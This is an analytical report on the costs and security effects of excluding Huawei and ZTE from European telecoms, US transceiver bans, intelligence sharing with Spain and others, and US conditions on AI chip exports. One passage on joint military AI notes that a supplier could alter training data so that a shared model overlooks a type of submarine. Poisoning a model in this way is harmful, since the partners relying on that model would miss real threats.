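With Huawei and ZTE gone, Ericsson and Nokia would face less competition in Europe. GSMA Intelligence measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all suppliers' market shares in per cent and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. For mobile equipment, the index would rise from 2,901 to 4,816, close to the 5,000 of a market split equally between two suppliers.

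To estimate the effect on prices, the study assumes that the remaining suppliers take over Huawei's and ZTE's sales in proportion to their current shares. A supplier that raises its prices then loses fewer customers, because some who would have switched to a Chinese company stay instead. From this and the suppliers' profit margins, the study calculates that prices would rise by 24% for mobile equipment, 19% for fixed networks and 10% for long-distance links. This would add about €8.5 billion to the cost of the purchases that operators have planned for 2027 to 2030.

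Competition authorities use the same calculation to decide which mergers to examine more closely. According to the study itself, the calculation does not predict actual prices, because it leaves out new entrants and possible expansion by smaller suppliers such as Samsung. Strand Consult adds that suppliers set prices in a world market and that Europe buys only about 12% of the world's mobile radio equipment. It also notes that the number of big suppliers has dropped from more than 20 to a handful over two decades, while prices have generally fallen. That argument is weak, because electronics usually get cheaper whoever makes them.

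Prices seem likely to rise, though probably by less than 24% for antennas. The effect could be worse in narrower markets. Three Chinese suppliers hold 70% of the world market for the equipment that connects homes to fibre, and GSMA Intelligence expects their exclusion to leave European operators with one large supplier, Nokia.

### The telecoms chiefs and NATO's money

On 15 September 2026, the heads of 17 European operators, including Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Telefónica, published an open letter opposing the draft law. Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026) reports their warning that it could cost the industry up to €40 billion. This figure is the top of GSMA Intelligence's range, so the letter adds political weight to that estimate but no new evidence. The three companies named here had also helped pay for the GSMA Intelligence study.

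Their trade association, Connect Europe, also commissioned a study from Assembly Research, which produced the 2019 British forecast. According to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout*, in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, the study warns of dropped calls and weaker indoor signals while engineers swap equipment, which could endanger hospitals and emergency services. Strand Consult offers Denmark as a counterexample. Two of its three mobile networks used to rely on high-risk suppliers, and the country now has some of the best 5G in Europe. Denmark shows that an orderly removal is possible, but it is a small, rich country that switched during an upgrade, so its experience doesn't show that Germany could do the same in three years.

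Connect Europe's letter, *Correcting the course to support European Tech Leadership*, covers much more than Huawei. The executives ask for permanent spectrum licences and easier mergers, and offer to build AI data centres and sovereign clouds in return. Beijing used the letter the next day, when a foreign ministry spokesman said it showed that the EU's approach was "harmful to others and costly to itself", according to Global Times' *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026).

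In May 2026 Joshua Young, the US State Department's China coordinator, told officials in Brussels to use defence funds to replace Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Straits Times' *US urges NATO allies to use defence funds to replace Huawei gear* (2026). One person familiar with the meeting said Young was referring to Germany. NATO members had agreed in 2025 to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035 and another 1.5% on related needs, though Spain refused the higher target. A NATO official confirmed that the 1.5% can pay for replacing network suppliers.

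GSMA Intelligence's central estimate of €35 billion would fit within NATO's target of 1.5% of GDP. Spread over three years, it is about 4% of that share of the EU's GDP. But the target only counts national spending, so governments would still have to find the money. Washington has also criticised allies for counting too much towards the target, and Italy considered including a suspension bridge. Public funding could also be unfair, because it would reward operators that kept Huawei over those that switched at their own expense. Germany has nevertheless considered paying its operators.

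### How much of the transceiver market is Chinese?

Transceivers present the problem on a larger scale. Cignal AI says Americans only ever installed about $150 million of Huawei equipment. That figure is hard to reconcile with a replacement bill of nearly $5 billion, even after adding ZTE's products and labour, and the firm may have counted only some kinds of equipment. But its broader comparison holds, because all the big American cloud companies use Chinese transceivers, and one supplier, Innolight, sold $2.6 billion of optical components for data centres in the first three months of 2026.

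Analysts agree that Chinese companies dominate the market but give different shares.

| What the analyst measured | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | Nearly two thirds | Counterpoint Research |
| Revenue from data-centre transceivers, 2025 | About 60% | Counterpoint Research |
| Revenue from data-centre optical components, early 2026 | About 60% | Cignal AI |
| Manufacturing capacity for modules | Roughly half | Cignal AI |

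*FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) gives 56% and also links the figure to manufacturing capacity. The share of units is higher than the share of revenue because Chinese companies sell more of the cheaper modules, or sell similar ones for less. If Counterpoint's two figures describe the same market, the average Chinese module costs about a quarter less than the average module from elsewhere. Capacity is the hardest to assign to a country because an analyst has to decide whether Innolight's factory in Thailand counts as Chinese.

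Market shares also change quickly. According to Cignal AI, Innolight's share of component revenue rose from 25% to 34% in a year, so careful analysts can disagree just because they looked at different quarters. The effect of a ban depends more on capacity outside Chinese control than on any of these shares, because that capacity determines how fast other suppliers can replace the banned ones.

### Two years or ten?

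The draft would bar only new models, so data centres could keep the modules they have. But makers constantly revise their products, so the ban would gradually cover every module data centres would want to buy. Cignal AI expects even a cheaper version of an existing module to count as new. It also expects modules of 3.2 terabits a second, four times today's common speed, to enter production in 2028.

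Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Cisco and the cloud company CoreWeave met White House officials in 2026 to argue against the Trump administration's China data centre curb. They said American companies could need up to a decade to comply, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). All six build or equip data centres, and the cloud companies among them would pay more and wait longer.

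Counterpoint Research gives a figure that seems much lower, but it is only a minimum. The firm estimates that Western makers such as Coherent and Lumentum could not absorb the volume of Innolight and Eoptolink within 12 to 24 months, and it does not say when they could. Cignal AI thinks the contract manufacturer Fabrinet would need years to replace the Chinese companies' output, because shortages already limit Fabrinet's shipments.

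Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* cites two unnamed makers of network equipment, who said that a rushed American factory would take two to three years to set up. Moving the whole supply chain to the United States would take perhaps five to ten years. The "decade" is therefore plausible if the rule requires American lasers, packaging and assembly, but much less plausible if a cloud company may buy from a Japanese or American supplier with a plant in Malaysia. One of the equipment makers feared that a ban would stop nearly all new building in the United States, but this is hard to believe because the rule leaves current models on sale.

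Delay would probably cost more than higher prices. One of the two makers said customers expect to pay 5% to 7% extra for American-made equipment, while manufacturers expect the premium to be nearer 25%. Even a 25% premium on transceivers would be a small part of the price of an AI cluster. But accelerators can't work together without their links. If $1 billion of accelerators lose their value evenly over five years, each quarter they sit idle waiting for transceivers wastes $50 million.

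A ban would also be hard to enforce. Innolight sells outside China under the name TeraHop, and Cignal AI asks whether a module that Innolight makes and Cisco relabels would count as Chinese. Stan (2026) observes in *US is drafting a ban on Chinese devices in data centres* that resellers and subsidiaries routinely undermine such bans.

The Pentagon added Innolight to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, but the FCC's new component rules in September did not cover transceivers. In mid-November, three people familiar with the separate import measure told Reuters that it was moving forward but could still be shelved. As of early December, there was no sign that the FCC had adopted it.

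### Indium phosphide

At the White House, the companies also warned that China might retaliate by banning exports of indium phosphide. Silicon emits light very poorly, so manufacturers build many of the lasers in fast transceivers on wafers of this compound. China refines most of the world's indium and has required export licences for indium phosphide since February 2025. A ban would hurt Coherent and Lumentum just when Washington needed them to expand.

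A Chinese export ban would hurt Chinese module makers too, since they need Western lasers and American customers. But if the United States had already banned their new products, Beijing would have less of that business to protect, so an American ban would make a Chinese export ban more likely.

China has already retaliated against other American restrictions. In August 2026 it began reviewing exports of drones and their parts to the United States case by case, and it barred a testing company from doing business in China for working with the FCC, according to The Next Web.

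### Why the benefit is so hard to measure

The cost studies do not put a value on security. GSMA Intelligence calls stronger network security a clear aim but estimates only the cost of achieving it. Strand Consult criticises this omission but doesn't estimate the benefit either.

Comparing European operators that kept Chinese radio equipment with those that removed it might not show whether removal makes networks safer, because serious security incidents may be too rare. About 30 operators have kept the equipment, and 70 have dropped it or soon will. Suppose each network with the equipment had a 1% chance of a serious incident every year, and removing it halved the risk. Over five years, the 30 networks together would average 1.5 incidents and the other 70 would average 1.75, which is too few to tell whether removal had helped.

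The incidents would also be hard to count, because victims keep many of them secret. Operators that replaced Huawei often installed newer software and tightened their access controls at the same time, so a researcher could not easily separate the effect of changing supplier from the effect of those upgrades. Governments exclude suppliers partly to prevent sabotage in a possible future war, so even twenty years without an incident would be weak evidence about whether exclusion works.

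Excluding Huawei was not enough to protect the largest American carriers from Chinese spying. They had kept the company out for years, and the Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke in anyway. Exclusion may still have helped, since hackers who have to find their own way in run more risk of discovery than those whose government can call on the supplier. But as long as known flaws stay open, exclusion probably adds little protection against ordinary spying, and operators might gain more security by fixing those flaws than by spending the same money on replacing antennas.

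It is easier to measure how exclusion affects supply risk than how it affects spying, because a government can count the sites where operators have replaced Huawei equipment. An operator that has done so no longer needs Huawei's spare parts or updates, so it isn't affected if Beijing or American sanctions cut them off.

### Dependence on fewer suppliers

Removing a supplier leaves operators more dependent on the ones that remain. In December 2018, tens of millions of customers of O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan lost mobile service on the same day because a certificate had expired in Ericsson's software, not because of an attack. When more networks share a supplier, a single mistake can disable more of them at once, and hackers can exploit a flaw in its products more widely.

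Those who favour exclusion reply that an accident is a different risk from a disruption ordered by a hostile government. Ericsson wanted its customers back online and fixed the fault within about a day. A supplier acting under orders would disrupt service at the worst moment, probably in many countries at once, and would not help with repairs. Strand Consult compares reliance on Huawei with Europe's reliance on Russian gas, which German politicians defended on commercial grounds until Russia cut supplies.

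The comparison with gas fits only partly, because gas runs out within months after deliveries stop, while installed antennas and transceivers keep working. A refusal to deliver would therefore do the most harm where companies are still building fast, as in AI data centres. For a finished phone network, the greater danger is a malicious update, which has no equivalent in the gas trade.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* proposes that allies escape both kinds of dependence by pooling demand. The research firm argues that no single Western market can match China's scale, so allies should agree on common standards that give trusted suppliers a market big enough to justify new factories. It also wants allies to deter Beijing from cutting off materials while those factories are being built. This would take years and require more agreement than the EU's own members have reached on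 Huawei.

For transceivers, the risk of spying through the modules is too small to justify a ban at this price, so the case for one depends on the risk that China stops deliveries. Suppose a ban cost $20 billion in delays and would save $100 billion if China ever did so. The ban would pay for itself only if the chance of a cutoff were above 20%, and that threshold would be higher if the ban provoked China to withhold indium phosphide.

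A government could lower both the cost and the risk by helping to create an alternative supply before it excludes foreign suppliers. The equipment makers who spoke to Fierce Network asked for subsidies and guaranteed buyers. They cited the federal broadband programme, in which officials asked manufacturers what they could build before setting the rules. Transceivers are also small enough to stockpile, which would cover several months without deliveries but would not protect against malicious firmware. Cignal AI says manufacturers will invest only if they trust the rules to last. Washington has given them little reason to, since it exempted optical modules from its 2025 tariffs and then drafted a ban on Chinese ones a year later.

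## Does a country's choice of supplier change what allies share with it?

Allies may share more secrets with a country that excludes suppliers they distrust, but none of the cost studies includes this possible benefit. American officials usually express the idea as a threat to share less with countries that buy from Huawei. They threatened Germany in 2019 and Britain in 2020, and in 2025 two senior members of Congress asked for limits on what the United States shares with Spain. No government has publicly confirmed carrying out such a threat.

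### How a government protects a secret it has shared

A government that shares intelligence keeps control over where it goes next, a rule officials call originator control. If the United States gives Spain a report about a terrorist cell in Marseille, Spain may not show it to France without American permission, even if it would help the French police. NATO applies the same rule to classified information from its members. The sender usually can't check who has read a report, so the rule depends on trust, and a sender that loses trust in the recipient can stop sending reports.

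A security authority must accredit a computer network before it can carry classified material. The authority checks the network's design, encryption, buildings and staff, then approves it for a certain level of secrecy. Contractors also need approval. In Spain, a company doing classified work and each employee it assigns must hold a security clearance, as Aina Calvo, a state secretary in the interior ministry, told a parliamentary committee (Cortes Generales, 2025). A phone company's ordinary network or a police database can fall outside these rules.

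A sender that doubts a recipient can also share less detail. American agencies often write two versions of a report. The full version might reveal that a warning about a railway station came from a tapped phone, while the shorter one gives only the warning. A country that receives the shorter version may never learn that the full one exists.

An American law of December 2020 requires the head of an intelligence agency to consider, when entering into a sharing agreement, how much of the partner's telecoms equipment comes from adversaries, particularly China and Russia. The law doesn't forbid any agreement.

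### Where a supplier could reach shared intelligence

The supplier of a civilian phone network poses less risk to the classified information allies share than people claim in political debate, because governments encrypt classified messages before they enter the network. The supplier could still track phones or delay traffic.

The supplier matters much more where material has to be decrypted or kept readable. A device that links a classified network to an ordinary one is an obvious target, because whoever controls it may be able to move data between the two. Storage equipment holds years of material in one place. Even if it has no outside connection, technicians have to maintain it, and a customer that sends a failed disk back to the manufacturer hands over any unencrypted data on it.

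A wiretap system is valuable to a foreign spy even if it contains no classified documents, because the list of tapped phones shows whom the police suspect. A Chinese intelligence officer who found his own number on the list would know to change his phone and drop his contacts. The Salt Typhoon hackers also targeted American wiretap systems.

Wiretaps can also expose an ally's secrets indirectly. Suppose the CIA gives the Spanish police a phone number that it got from an informant in a smuggling ring, and the police tap it with a judge's permission. The CIA's report stays on a classified network, but the number is now in the wiretap system, where anyone who sees it may be able to identify the informant.

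### The warnings to Germany

In March 2019 Richard Grenell, the American ambassador in Berlin, warned Germany's economy minister in a letter that the United States could not keep sharing intelligence at the same level if Germany let Huawei or other Chinese suppliers into its future 5G networks. That week NATO's top commander, General Curtis Scaparrotti, gave Congress a narrower warning that NATO forces would stop communicating over Germany's defence communications systems if Chinese equipment ended up in them.

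Scaparrotti's position follows from the ordinary rules for accrediting networks. Grenell's is harder to defend on technical grounds, because he threatened to share less with Germany's intelligence services because of a decision about civilian antennas. It made more sense as a bargaining position, since Germany had much to lose.

Chancellor Angela Merkel replied that Germany would set its own security standards, and it didn't ban Huawei. By 2023 Chinese suppliers accounted for 59% of Germany's 5G infrastructure, according to an article by Enrique Dans for the think tank CEPA. Yet in early 2024 American intelligence discovered a Russian plan to murder the head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall and warned Berlin, CNN reported. The warning probably came from a sensitive source, and Washington gave it to a country that had ignored Grenell's condition, though one warning can't show that sharing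 stayed at its old level.

### Britain's two decisions

On 28 January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply part of its 5G networks. It barred high-risk suppliers from the core and from sensitive sites such as military bases, and limited them to 35% of the rest of the network, including the antennas. The cap was meant to keep operators from depending on one such supplier. Officials thought they could manage the remaining risk, partly because a British inspection centre had studied Huawei's products for nearly a decade.

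Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, so if Washington had cut intelligence sharing, it would also have lost the intelligence that Britain collects. Andrew Parker, then head of the domestic security service MI5, said before the decision that he had no reason to think the relationship would suffer. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that month to end intelligence sharing with any country that used Huawei in its 5G networks, but Congress never passed it. Two days after the decision, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in London that American information would travel only over networks Washington trusted, and that the Five Eyes relationship would remain strong. In February Grenell repeated his threat, this time on President Trump's instructions and against any country that chose an untrustworthy supplier.

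On 14 July the government reversed its decision. It banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The official reason was how American sanctions affected Huawei's chips. Washington had tightened the sanctions in May to stop foreign factories from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre no longer believed it could vouch for the replacement chips.

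Trump took credit for the reversal, saying he had personally persuaded many countries to drop Huawei. Matt Hancock, a British cabinet minister, answered that the decision rested on a technical assessment. They could both be right, since Trump's sanctions had changed the assessment. The official reason was probably not the only one, because some of the government's own MPs had rebelled over Huawei in March. Still, ministers had let Huawei in that January despite knowing about the threat to intelligence sharing, so the sanctions explain the reversal better than the threat does.

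### Troops and fighter aircraft

Washington has also linked allies' choice of suppliers to where it stations its forces. Early drafts of the US defence act for 2021 threatened the planned move of two squadrons of F-35 fighters to the British base at Lakenheath. Section 1058 of the final act allows such deployments but requires the defence secretary to consider the risks to American personnel, equipment and operations first, along with ways to reduce them. The requirement applies before the Pentagon permanently bases a major weapon system, or an extra unit at least as large as a battalion, a squadron or a warship, in a country whose 5G networks contain equipment from high-risk suppliers such as Huawei and ZTE.

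The clause has not kept American forces out of countries that use Huawei equipment. The first F-35s reached Lakenheath in December 2021, when British operators still had six years to finish removing Huawei equipment. In October 2024 a fifth American destroyer moved to the naval base at Rota in Spain. The Diplomat in Spain reports a parliamentary question about whether Huawei's role in Spanish networks could lead Washington to reduce its presence in Spain, but the question isn't evidence of any such plan.

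The United Arab Emirates may have lost more by choosing Huawei. In November 2020 the Trump administration told Congress it intended to sell the country up to 50 F-35s for about $10 billion. American officials later worried that Huawei's mobile network could collect information about the aircraft. In June 2021 Bloomberg reported that Washington wanted Huawei out within about four years, before the first deliveries, while Emirati officials wanted more time and an affordable replacement. The Emirates suspended the talks that December, citing technical requirements, limits on how they could use the aircraft, and cost. In 2024 an Emirati official told Reuters that the country didn't expect to reopen the talks.

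Huawei was one of several obstacles to selling F-35s to the Emirates. Washington also suspected China of building a military site at an Emirati port, and some members of Congress wanted to protect Israel's military advantage. The United States has not applied its condition on Huawei consistently, either. In November 2025 Trump said he would sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia, where telecom operators also use Huawei equipment. Similar concerns about Chinese equipment came up when Washington negotiated chip exports to the Gulf. Washington can insist on conditions more easily in a fighter sale than in routine intelligence sharing, because the buyer waits years for delivery and the seller can refuse at any point.

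### Spain's wiretap storage

Spanish police keep the phone calls they record with a judge's permission in a system called SITEL. In July 2025 the Spanish news site The Objective reported that the interior ministry had paid Huawei €12.3 million to maintain these wiretaps, under contracts that reportedly ran from 2021 to 2025 (Matishak, 2025, *Lawmakers call on DNI to review intel sharing with Spain*). The recordings come from investigations into terrorism, drug trafficking and corruption, and are stored on Huawei's OceanStor 6800 V5 machines.

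On 16 July the chairmen of the two congressional intelligence committees, Cotton and Crawford (2025), wrote to Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence. They argued that Chinese law could force Huawei to give Beijing access, which would let China follow Spanish investigations of Chinese spies. They asked her to review sharing with Spain's intelligence, defence and law enforcement services, but not to end it completely. Until Spain removed Huawei, they wanted anything Spain received "redacted of details that should not be shared with the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. They cited only The Objective's article, so the letter adds no evidence that China had obtained any recordings.

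The Spanish government answered that Huawei supplied a minor part of an isolated and audited system. It added that neither classified information nor Spain's intelligence service, the CNI, was involved (Basteiro, 2025, *Spain Confirms Huawei Use for Wiretaps, Denies Security Risk*). Calvo gave parliament a fuller defence that December, describing Huawei as "the box, not the connection". She said the ministry had no contract with Huawei, because it bought the equipment through a purchasing system for accredited companies, all of them European. She added that the police had bought this way since 2011.

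The technical risk is about the same whoever signed the contract, because Huawei designs the machine and writes its firmware. The system's isolation is a better argument that the recordings are safe. A storage machine without an outside connection can't send recordings to China, so a spy would need help from a maintenance worker or a way in through another machine. An anonymous senior police official told The Objective that Huawei could obviously get at the recordings. The only reason he gives, as quoted in The European Conservative's *Police Warn*, is that they were on Huawei's equipment, and he doesn't explain how anyone would get them out.

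Outsiders can't check how well the system is isolated. An opposition senator complained at the same hearing that parliament had seen neither the contract nor the security assessment behind it. The claim that SITEL holds no classified information doesn't resolve the American concern, because knowing which number is being tapped can reveal a tip from an ally.

The government has also been inconsistent. In August 2025 it cancelled a contract with the Spanish operator Telefónica over Huawei equipment, citing digital security and strategic autonomy, as an opposition member reminded the Cortes Generales (2026). The equipment was for a network connecting universities and research centres, which seems less sensitive than police wiretaps.

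In August 2025 Montserrat (2025), a Spanish conservative in the European Parliament, asked the European Commission about the contract's risks to intelligence cooperation in *Riesgos para la seguridad judicial y la integridad de la cooperación*. On 17 September the Commission warned that the contract could increase the risk of foreign interference, The Diplomat in Spain reported. In February 2026 Markéta Gregorová, who leads the European Parliament's work on CSA2, said Spain's decision could "poison the well of European intelligence sharing", according to the local newspaper The Leader. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a member from Spain's governing Socialist Party, replied that there was no risk of espionage. Neither offered evidence that data had leaked or that an ally had withheld anything. According to *Huawei*, in the Catalan newspaper Ara, the claim that the company passes information to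 Beijing has never been proven.

Spain was still buying and defending Huawei equipment in November 2026. It asked the EU to protect existing public contracts with the company from any ban, according to El Español's *El Gobierno de Sánchez exige a la UE un blindaje* (2026). The interior ministry also chose Huawei servers to store the signature records of Spain's electronic identity card for 15 years, according to Sierra's *Interior entrega a Huawei durante 15 años la custodia del historial* (2026).

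Spain may soon stop using Huawei equipment to store wiretaps. Barro's *El PP auditará si China accedió a escuchas policiales sobre corrupción* (2026) reports that police units working with SITEL expected to abandon Huawei if the government changed, and that the opposition People's Party planned to audit whether China had gained access to wiretaps in corruption cases. On 29 November, the People's Party and the far-right party Vox won a majority between them. Their expected coalition would make Alberto Núñez Feijóo prime minister (PBS News, *Conservative and far-right parties win Spain’s national election, defeating Pedro Sánchez*, 2026). As of early December, the old government was still in office, and nobody had announced that the equipment would be removed. An audit could provide the first independent evidence about the system, though the party that ordered it would have a political interest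 in the result.

### Has anyone shared less?

There is no public confirmation that any ally has reduced intelligence sharing with Spain. In February 2026 an opposition member told the Cortes Generales that Spain was already starting to lose information, but gave no example. He asked the government to assess the effect on sharing. Amparo Valcarce, the state secretary for defence, didn't promise an assessment and replied that Spain's EU and NATO partners were "very calm". Her reply is weak reassurance, because partners who removed details from their reports would have no reason to tell her.

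Governments sometimes admit to sharing less intelligence. In March 2025 the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week to push it towards peace talks, and the CIA's director confirmed the pause. That October the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more careful about what they shared with Washington. Neither case was about a supplier, but they suggest that a complete halt in sharing with Spain would probably have become public by now, while redactions could easily have gone unnoticed.

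Carrying out the threat would also hurt the United States. Spain's police investigate jihadist networks and drug shipments that matter to American agencies, and Spain could respond by sharing less. This is a good reason to expect the United States to redact selectively rather than cut sharing in general. It also makes the threat less convincing to allies, who know what they provide in return.

A narrower rule, for suppliers of wiretap and intelligence systems, might work better. *The Huawei Dilemma*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, notes that the EU's 5G toolbox covers telecoms networks, but neither the EU nor NATO has a similar framework for these suppliers. The article proposes binding standards and suggests that governments show partners edited versions of their risk assessments for major contracts. Spain could share such assessments without a new law. An assessment showing how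 it encrypts wiretap recordings and who maintains the machines would give allies more information than a promise that the system is secure.

### Pooled data and shared models

Joint military AI makes originator control harder to apply. A government can refuse permission to pass on a report it has shared, and can ask a partner to delete its copy. But once a partner has trained a model on the report, deleting the file doesn't remove what the model learned from it, and the model may reproduce parts of its training data. Before training, partners therefore have to agree on who may use the model, where its weights may be stored and what happens if a partner leaves.

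Britain, Australia and the United States have already shared military AI models. In April 2023 they tested drones and ground vehicles at Upavon in southern England, using models they had developed jointly to detect and track military targets. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported that the teams retrained models during flight and exchanged them between countries. In December 2023 the three governments announced that they would use common AI algorithms, including on P-8A patrol aircraft, to analyse data from each other's sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines.

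In a project like this, one partner's supplier could endanger the others in two ways. If an untrusted company maintains the machines that hold the shared weights, it may be able to copy a model that all three countries paid for. If it can alter the training data, it could train the model to overlook one type of submarine. The second danger may be worse, because all the partners would use the faulty model and might not notice the fault until they needed the model.

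No country is publicly known to have lost its place in a joint military AI project because of its supplier. The three partners at Upavon are a poor test, since they had all restricted Huawei before they began. NATO's members are more divided over Huawei. In March 2025 the alliance bought Maven, an AI system for military planning and intelligence analysis, from the American company Palantir for its operational command. It did not publicly require Germany or Spain to remove Huawei from their phone networks first.

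That seems reasonable, provided NATO controls the machines that run the system and the connections to them. For a joint model, allies need to know who supplies and maintains the computers that store its data, train it and run it. A partner with Huawei antennas in its phone network could meet strict rules for those computers. Hiring a careless cloud contractor could cause a partner to fail them even if it has no Chinese phone equipment.

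## What supplier conditions does Washington attach to AI chips and partnerships?

Many countries can buy advanced American AI chips only with a licence from the US government, so Washington can ask a buyer to give up Chinese equipment in return for one. The leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates gave up Huawei equipment to get Nvidia's chips, although the offer of F-35 fighters did not get Huawei out of the country.

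### G42 drops Huawei

G42 builds data centres and AI models in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. G42 used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, and American officials feared that it might pass American technology to China.

In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both China and the United States. G42's investment fund sold its Chinese holdings soon afterwards. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board. The New York Times reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations under security terms worked out with the US government. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told the newspaper that nobody could be in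 both China's camp and America's on new technology.

Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is a binding contract between two companies, Microsoft and G42, which gave assurances to both governments. It covers data centre security, compliance with export controls and checks on customers. Smith told Reuters that if G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could claim damages before arbitrators in London. Enforcement therefore depends partly on a company that earns money from the partnership. The full text of the agreement is not public, and neither is any audit of how much Chinese equipment G42 removed.

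The condition was also narrow, applying to G42 but not to Emirati mobile operators, which kept using Huawei. That scope is sensible if the aim is to protect chips.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to replace deals like this one with a single global rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers.

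| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national limit |
| 2 | Most of the world, including the UAE, India, Singapore, Israel and Poland | A national limit up to the end of 2027, with exceptions |
| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau | Almost none |

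The limit for a Tier 2 country was about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and a government could double it by signing a security arrangement with Washington.

Companies could also apply for approval to build beyond the limit. A cloud company from a Tier 1 country had to keep at least three quarters of its AI computing power in Tier 1 countries and could put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. Approved companies had to screen staff, report to the Commerce Department and protect their data centres to roughly the standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. Officials would also look at a company's suppliers and its ties to China, so a data centre full of Huawei equipment would have made approval unlikely.

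The rule offended many of the countries Washington wanted as partners. It put ten EU members in Tier 1 and the other 17 in Tier 2. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, the UAE, India and Singapore objected to their second-class status.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Older rules then applied again, requiring a licence to export the most advanced chips to the UAE and Kazakhstan but generally not to Malaysia or India.

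On the same day, the Commerce Department warned about Huawei's Ascend chips. It believed Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without the necessary licence, so anyone who used them might also be breaking American law. The department first announced that using the chips anywhere in the world was a violation, then softened this to a warning about the risk. Washington had dropped its limits on how many American chips most countries could buy, but was now trying to stop those countries from buying Chinese ones.

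### The partnership with the UAE

Two days later, President Trump announced an AI partnership in Abu Dhabi. Its centrepiece is a campus of data centres that G42 is building, with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI and its partners, who planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

The American and Emirati governments published summaries of their deal but not the full terms. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to America's and to stop others from diverting American technology. It also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The summaries name no supplier that the UAE must drop. Reuters reported, citing people familiar with a draft, that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies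 in the country.

The known approvals are much smaller. In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. New licences from September allowed it to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. Later in November, the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. That is about a third of what G42 would get each year under the draft Reuters described.

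A licence permits a delivery but does not show that it took place, and neither government publishes a count of the chips that have arrived. Licensing case by case gives Washington more control than the headline number suggests, because it can withhold the next licence if G42 breaks the terms of the last one. But outsiders cannot judge whether the terms are strict or whether anyone checks that G42 follows them.

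### What the Pax Silica signatories agreed to

The *Pax Silica Declaration* extends the idea of a trusted group of partners from chips to the whole AI supply chain, including minerals, energy, networks and AI models. Its signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". They also want to build "trusted information networks", including fibre-optic cables and data centres.

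The declaration does not mention China or Huawei, and it does not define "trusted". It has no list of banned suppliers, no deadline and no penalty. The signatories only "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the declaration introduced no new chip policy and should be read as a political signal.

The Korea Times (2025) reported seven founding signatories. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten signatories joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Italy joined in July.

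| Joined | Signatories |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| Before the June 2026 summit | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, UAE |
| June 2026 summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |
| July 2026 | Italy |

Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Canada, a member of the Five Eyes, is missing, and critics see its absence as one of the initiative's inconsistencies, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

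The Pax Silica declaration did not require the EU or Germany, which signed separately, to exclude any supplier. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) describes it as a commitment to work with partners on AI and supply chain security. Five months after the EU signed, member states dropped country designation from CSA2. Germany was a leading opponent of an EU-wide ban on Huawei.

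### American packages for partners

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export "full-stack" American AI packages, in which a group of companies offers a foreign buyer everything from chips, networks and cloud services to models and applications. The Atlantic Council reports that Pax Silica signatories will get "concierge" services to help them buy these packages. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees Pax Silica as the front end of an effort to promote American technology.

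A package like this can keep Chinese suppliers out without a ban, because a ministry that buys its chips, switches and cloud service together from one American group has little left to buy from Huawei. The ministry also becomes more dependent on American companies, even though the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) advertises the programme as giving allies "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies".

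Partner countries' own companies have been harder to include in the American packages. At the summit in India in February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced an initiative to integrate them. The Atlantic Council points out that the Commerce Department's guidance in March did not mention the initiative, and that foreign companies appeared to be ineligible to join the groups that make the offers. If so, a country with its own cloud or network industry would have to choose between the package and its own suppliers.

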